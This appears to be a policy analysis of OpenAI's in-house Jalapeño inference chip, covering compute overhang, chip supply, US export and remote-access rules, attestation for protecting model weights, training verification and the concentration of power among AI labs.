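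In a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a defender of Altman replied that computing will get cheaper anyway unless governments ban science altogether. The commenter argued that labs would catch up very quickly after a pause on large training runs, and that this would be the most dangerous period. The commenter added that steady progress would give safety researchers more time with advanced models, when their work is most productive.

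This is a good argument against pausing AI research while chip production continues, but a much weaker one for building more chip factories, which would make the catch-up after a pause even faster. An overhang can exist even if chips are scarce and labs use every one they can get, because a lab that discovered a much better model could quickly move chips from ordinary users to its own research.

Inference-only chips such as Jalapeño are suited to running many copies of a finished model. They can also help with training, because labs now train models partly on answers the models generate themselves, and generating those answers is inference.

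Jalapeño's estimated savings over a GB300, given earlier, were 7% to 41%. If OpenAI spent all of the savings on more computing, it would get 8% to 69% more computing for the same money. The capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the gain equals roughly one to seven months of growth at that pace. OpenAI would get this gain only once, and only if it could find the extra chips.

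### Whether a lab's chip adds to world supply

In a shortage, a new chip design mostly changes who gets the existing manufacturing capacity. US officials already treat foundry capacity as limited. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions on chip sales to China that are meant to protect the foundry capacity needed for similar or better chips.

Moving capacity to a lab's own chip could reduce the world's total computing. A Jalapeño does less work than a GB300, so if both chips needed the same amount of scarce memory, each GB300 replaced by a Jalapeño would reduce the total by 15% to 25% of a GB300's work, even if the switch saved OpenAI money. If electricity is the limit, switching to Jalapeño increases the total because it does more work per watt.

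Over several years, large orders from labs may lead TSMC and the memory makers to expand. Nvidia's orders have the same effect, so this is a weak reason to think that in-house chips increase supply. Cerebras adds more supply when memory is the bottleneck, because its chips don't use high-bandwidth memory, though they still need wafers. The clearest additions would come from new factories, such as Terafab or the ones Altman planned. The surplus argument is therefore a serious objection to Altman's factory plan but a fairly weak one to Jalapeño.

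A lab's chip orders may also make it harder for the lab to slow down. Altman suggested in his OpenAI essay that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing used for new models. If 10 gigawatts of custom chips cost about $60 billion a year to own and run, leaving half of them idle would waste $30 billion a year. A limit on training alone would be easier to accept, because the lab could still use its inference chips to serve customers.

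### Why governments watch chips

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of how governments could oversee AI through computing, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply someone, officials can count chips, and very few companies make them. Governments can therefore use computing to see who is able to train advanced models, influence who gets chips, and enforce rules.

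If Nvidia sells most accelerators, a government that wants to know who has them can start by asking Nvidia. Each lab that designs its own chip makes Nvidia's answer less complete.

| What a government may want to know | If the lab uses Nvidia chips | If the lab uses its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the lab has | Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies have records | The design partner, foundry and memory makers have records |
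| How powerful each chip is | Nvidia publishes specifications, and outsiders can test the chip | The lab decides what to publish |
| Where the chips are | Nvidia and its distributors know the first destination | The lab and its data centre partners know |
| What the chips are doing | The lab knows, and its cloud company may know part of it | The same |

The number of chips is still fairly easy to find out, because TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for each design and the three memory makers know how many stacks they have shipped. These companies supply nearly every accelerator designer outside China, so a government could learn more from them than from Broadcom.

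OpenAI chose which Jalapeño performance results to publish, and outsiders can't test the chip themselves because OpenAI doesn't sell it. Outsiders' estimates of a lab's computing power become less reliable as chips that only the lab can measure make up more of its supply.

Counting chips also does not show whether a lab is serving customers or training a dangerous model, which is the most important question. Governments lose some useful information when labs design their own chips, but chip counts had this limit even when labs bought everything from Nvidia.

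### How US export rules treat custom chips

US export controls classify a chip by its performance, regardless of who sells it. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists GPUs, TPUs and ASICs together. The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and Jalapeño almost certainly exceeds the threshold too.

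The 2025 rule makes foundries responsible for much of the checking. A foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a controlled AI chip. It can accept a designer's statement that the chip is not controlled if the government has approved the designer or the designer meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company generally has to show that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

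The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count without trusting the designer, by multiplying the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre by the chip's area. At 150 million per square millimetre, for example, a 200-square-millimetre chip reaches the limit of 30 billion. The largest chips a foundry can print in one piece are about four times that size, so a lab could not easily pass off a large accelerator as an ordinary processor.

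Whether a lab is an approved chip designer affects how much the government learns about its chips. As of June 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) listed Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Broadcom and Cerebras as approved designers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A designer from Taiwan or certain friendly countries can instead count as "authorized" if it gives the foundry information about itself. The foundry must then report every quarter which controlled chips it has sold for that designer, and how many.

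Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security could therefore receive more regular information about a newcomer's chips than about Google's. It is unclear whether the exemption covers Jalapeño, because OpenAI did the core design but Broadcom, an approved company, did much of the physical design.

The easier status will soon become temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and applicants can then remain authorized for 180 days. A company that applied on the last day would keep that status until the end of June 2027. At OpenAI's pace, Anthropic would not finish its first design until around the end of 2027, so it will probably need either approval or an approved partner.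 Officials expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. US officials had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

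The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

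The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 330 of Google's TPUv7s. The operator has to add up the computing in linked data centres, so it cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. The same limit applies to custom chips, so a Chinese lab cannot avoid the rule by renting TPUs instead of Nvidia GPUs.

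The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. An American lab could therefore put its own chips in a Brazilian data centre without a licence, but the government would learn about the shipment.

The third change affects who can design a chip for production abroad. Designers in those five countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager, and neither can designers from China and several other countries. Foundries now need a statement from an approved or authorized designer instead. According to Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper, the government wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces small enough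 to pass the test.

These rules show that the government can still control custom chips through the foundry. But they are meant to keep computing power from foreign adversaries, and they give officials almost no information about what an American lab does with its chips at home. In his 2023 essay, Altman called for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size. The US would need a different kind of law to get that insight, whether the lab used its own chips or Nvidia's.

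### Protecting models and proving how chips are used

A lab that designs its own chip can choose its security features. The most useful one for protecting a model's weights is attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running before it receives anything secret.

The manufacturer puts a different secret key into each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. When the chip starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. The lab's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the server sends the key that decrypts the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights from storage would have only encrypted data, and a chip with altered software would not receive the decryption key.

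In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for model weights to stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip. Nvidia's H100 already offered attestation, a cryptographic check of a chip's identity and firmware, so a lab does not need its own chip to get it. Designing its own chip mainly lets a lab fit the protection to its systems and fix weaknesses without waiting for a supplier.

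The same feature could help outsiders check how a lab uses its chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and that the lab should keep a record of each large training run. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the lab to show which run produced each one. The inspector could then repeat a short part of that run to check the lab's record.

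Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a lab had used 5% of its chips for a hidden training run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time. The inspector could repeat the calculation in the lab's own building, so the training data would not have to leave it.

Apparently no lab has announced that its chip will let outsiders verify training in this way. OpenAI's published results for Jalapeño concern speed, efficiency and software. Google has come closest with Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025 and reviewed by the security firm NCC Group. This service processes personal data on TPUs in a protected environment that even Google's staff are not supposed to be able to enter. It protects users' data but doesn't show a regulator which models Google is training.

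An in-house chip also makes it harder for outsiders to trust the evidence. A lab that controls the chip's secret keys and writes its basic software could make it sign a false report. With an Nvidia chip, the lab would have to get Nvidia's help or break the chip's security. Nvidia is not entirely neutral, since it owns $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, but it would risk its whole business if customers or governments caught it falsifying reports.

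A lab could reduce the problem by using an open security design such as Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together. Outside experts could then inspect the design, and an independent company could put the keys into the chips at the factory. Someone would still have to check that the chips matched the inspected design, perhaps by taking a few apart.

Inspectors could also rely less on the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that combines security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A monitoring device would work even if inspectors did not trust the chip's designer, but much of this technology still needs development and testing. For now, in-house chips offer a real opportunity to improve security, but their benefit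 to outside verification is still theoretical.

### Concentration and Nvidia's position

In an August 2026 interview, Altman warned that too few people could come to control AI and argued that society should decide its direction. He feared that people worried about losing control of AI might give up too much liberty for safety, which could itself leave a few companies in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

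A lab that owns both leading models and the chips they run on could also concentrate power. It could run its models for less than its rivals, spend the savings on better models, and refuse to sell the chip to anyone else. Smaller labs could not easily copy this, because they need too few chips to recover the cost of developing one. Large labs may also reserve memory that smaller labs need.

The best reply is that Nvidia already dominates the supply of AI chips. If the largest labs used more of their own chips, Nvidia would eventually have more reason to offer smaller customers better prices, though it has not done so during the shortage.

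Competition authorities have looked mainly at investments and cloud contracts. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. The report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

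Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and opened no full merger investigation. It decided in 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal fell outside its merger rules. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These decisions concerned whether merger law applied, so they don't show that the partnerships are good for competition.

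Authorities have little chance to examine an in-house chip under merger law, because the lab doesn't buy another company. A takeover of a chip company would be much easier to challenge. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later. Smaller stakes can escape attention, especially non-voting shares like those OpenAI holds in Cerebras.

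### In-house and separate chip companies compared

The comparison below assumes that the separate company sells to many customers and that no lab controls it.

| Effect | Lab's own chip | Separate chip company |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | One lab gets cheaper computing | Its rivals get it too, so the whole industry may move faster |
| Government oversight | Officials have to get most information from the lab, its design partner and manufacturers | Officials can also ask a seller with records of every customer |
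| Security and verification | The lab can add features quickly, but outsiders have to trust it | The lab has to persuade the company, which can then vouch for the chip |
| Concentration | One lab depends less on Nvidia | Smaller labs get another supplier |

A separate chip company is better for outside oversight and for limiting concentration. It may be worse for safety if it speeds up AI progress, but competition between several labs could be safer than one lab having a large lead, or more dangerous if it makes them all rush. The better choice for security depends on whether the main threat is theft, which the lab has strong reason to prevent, or the lab itself.

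Most of these advantages shrink when one lab dominates the chip company. Some of OpenAI's competitors benefit less from Cerebras because of its exclusivity clause. Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI would also make it a less independent witness if an inspector asked how OpenAI was using its chips. Even so, Cerebras had to describe its contract with OpenAI when it offered shares to the public. OpenAI has published no comparable account of its agreement with Broadcom.
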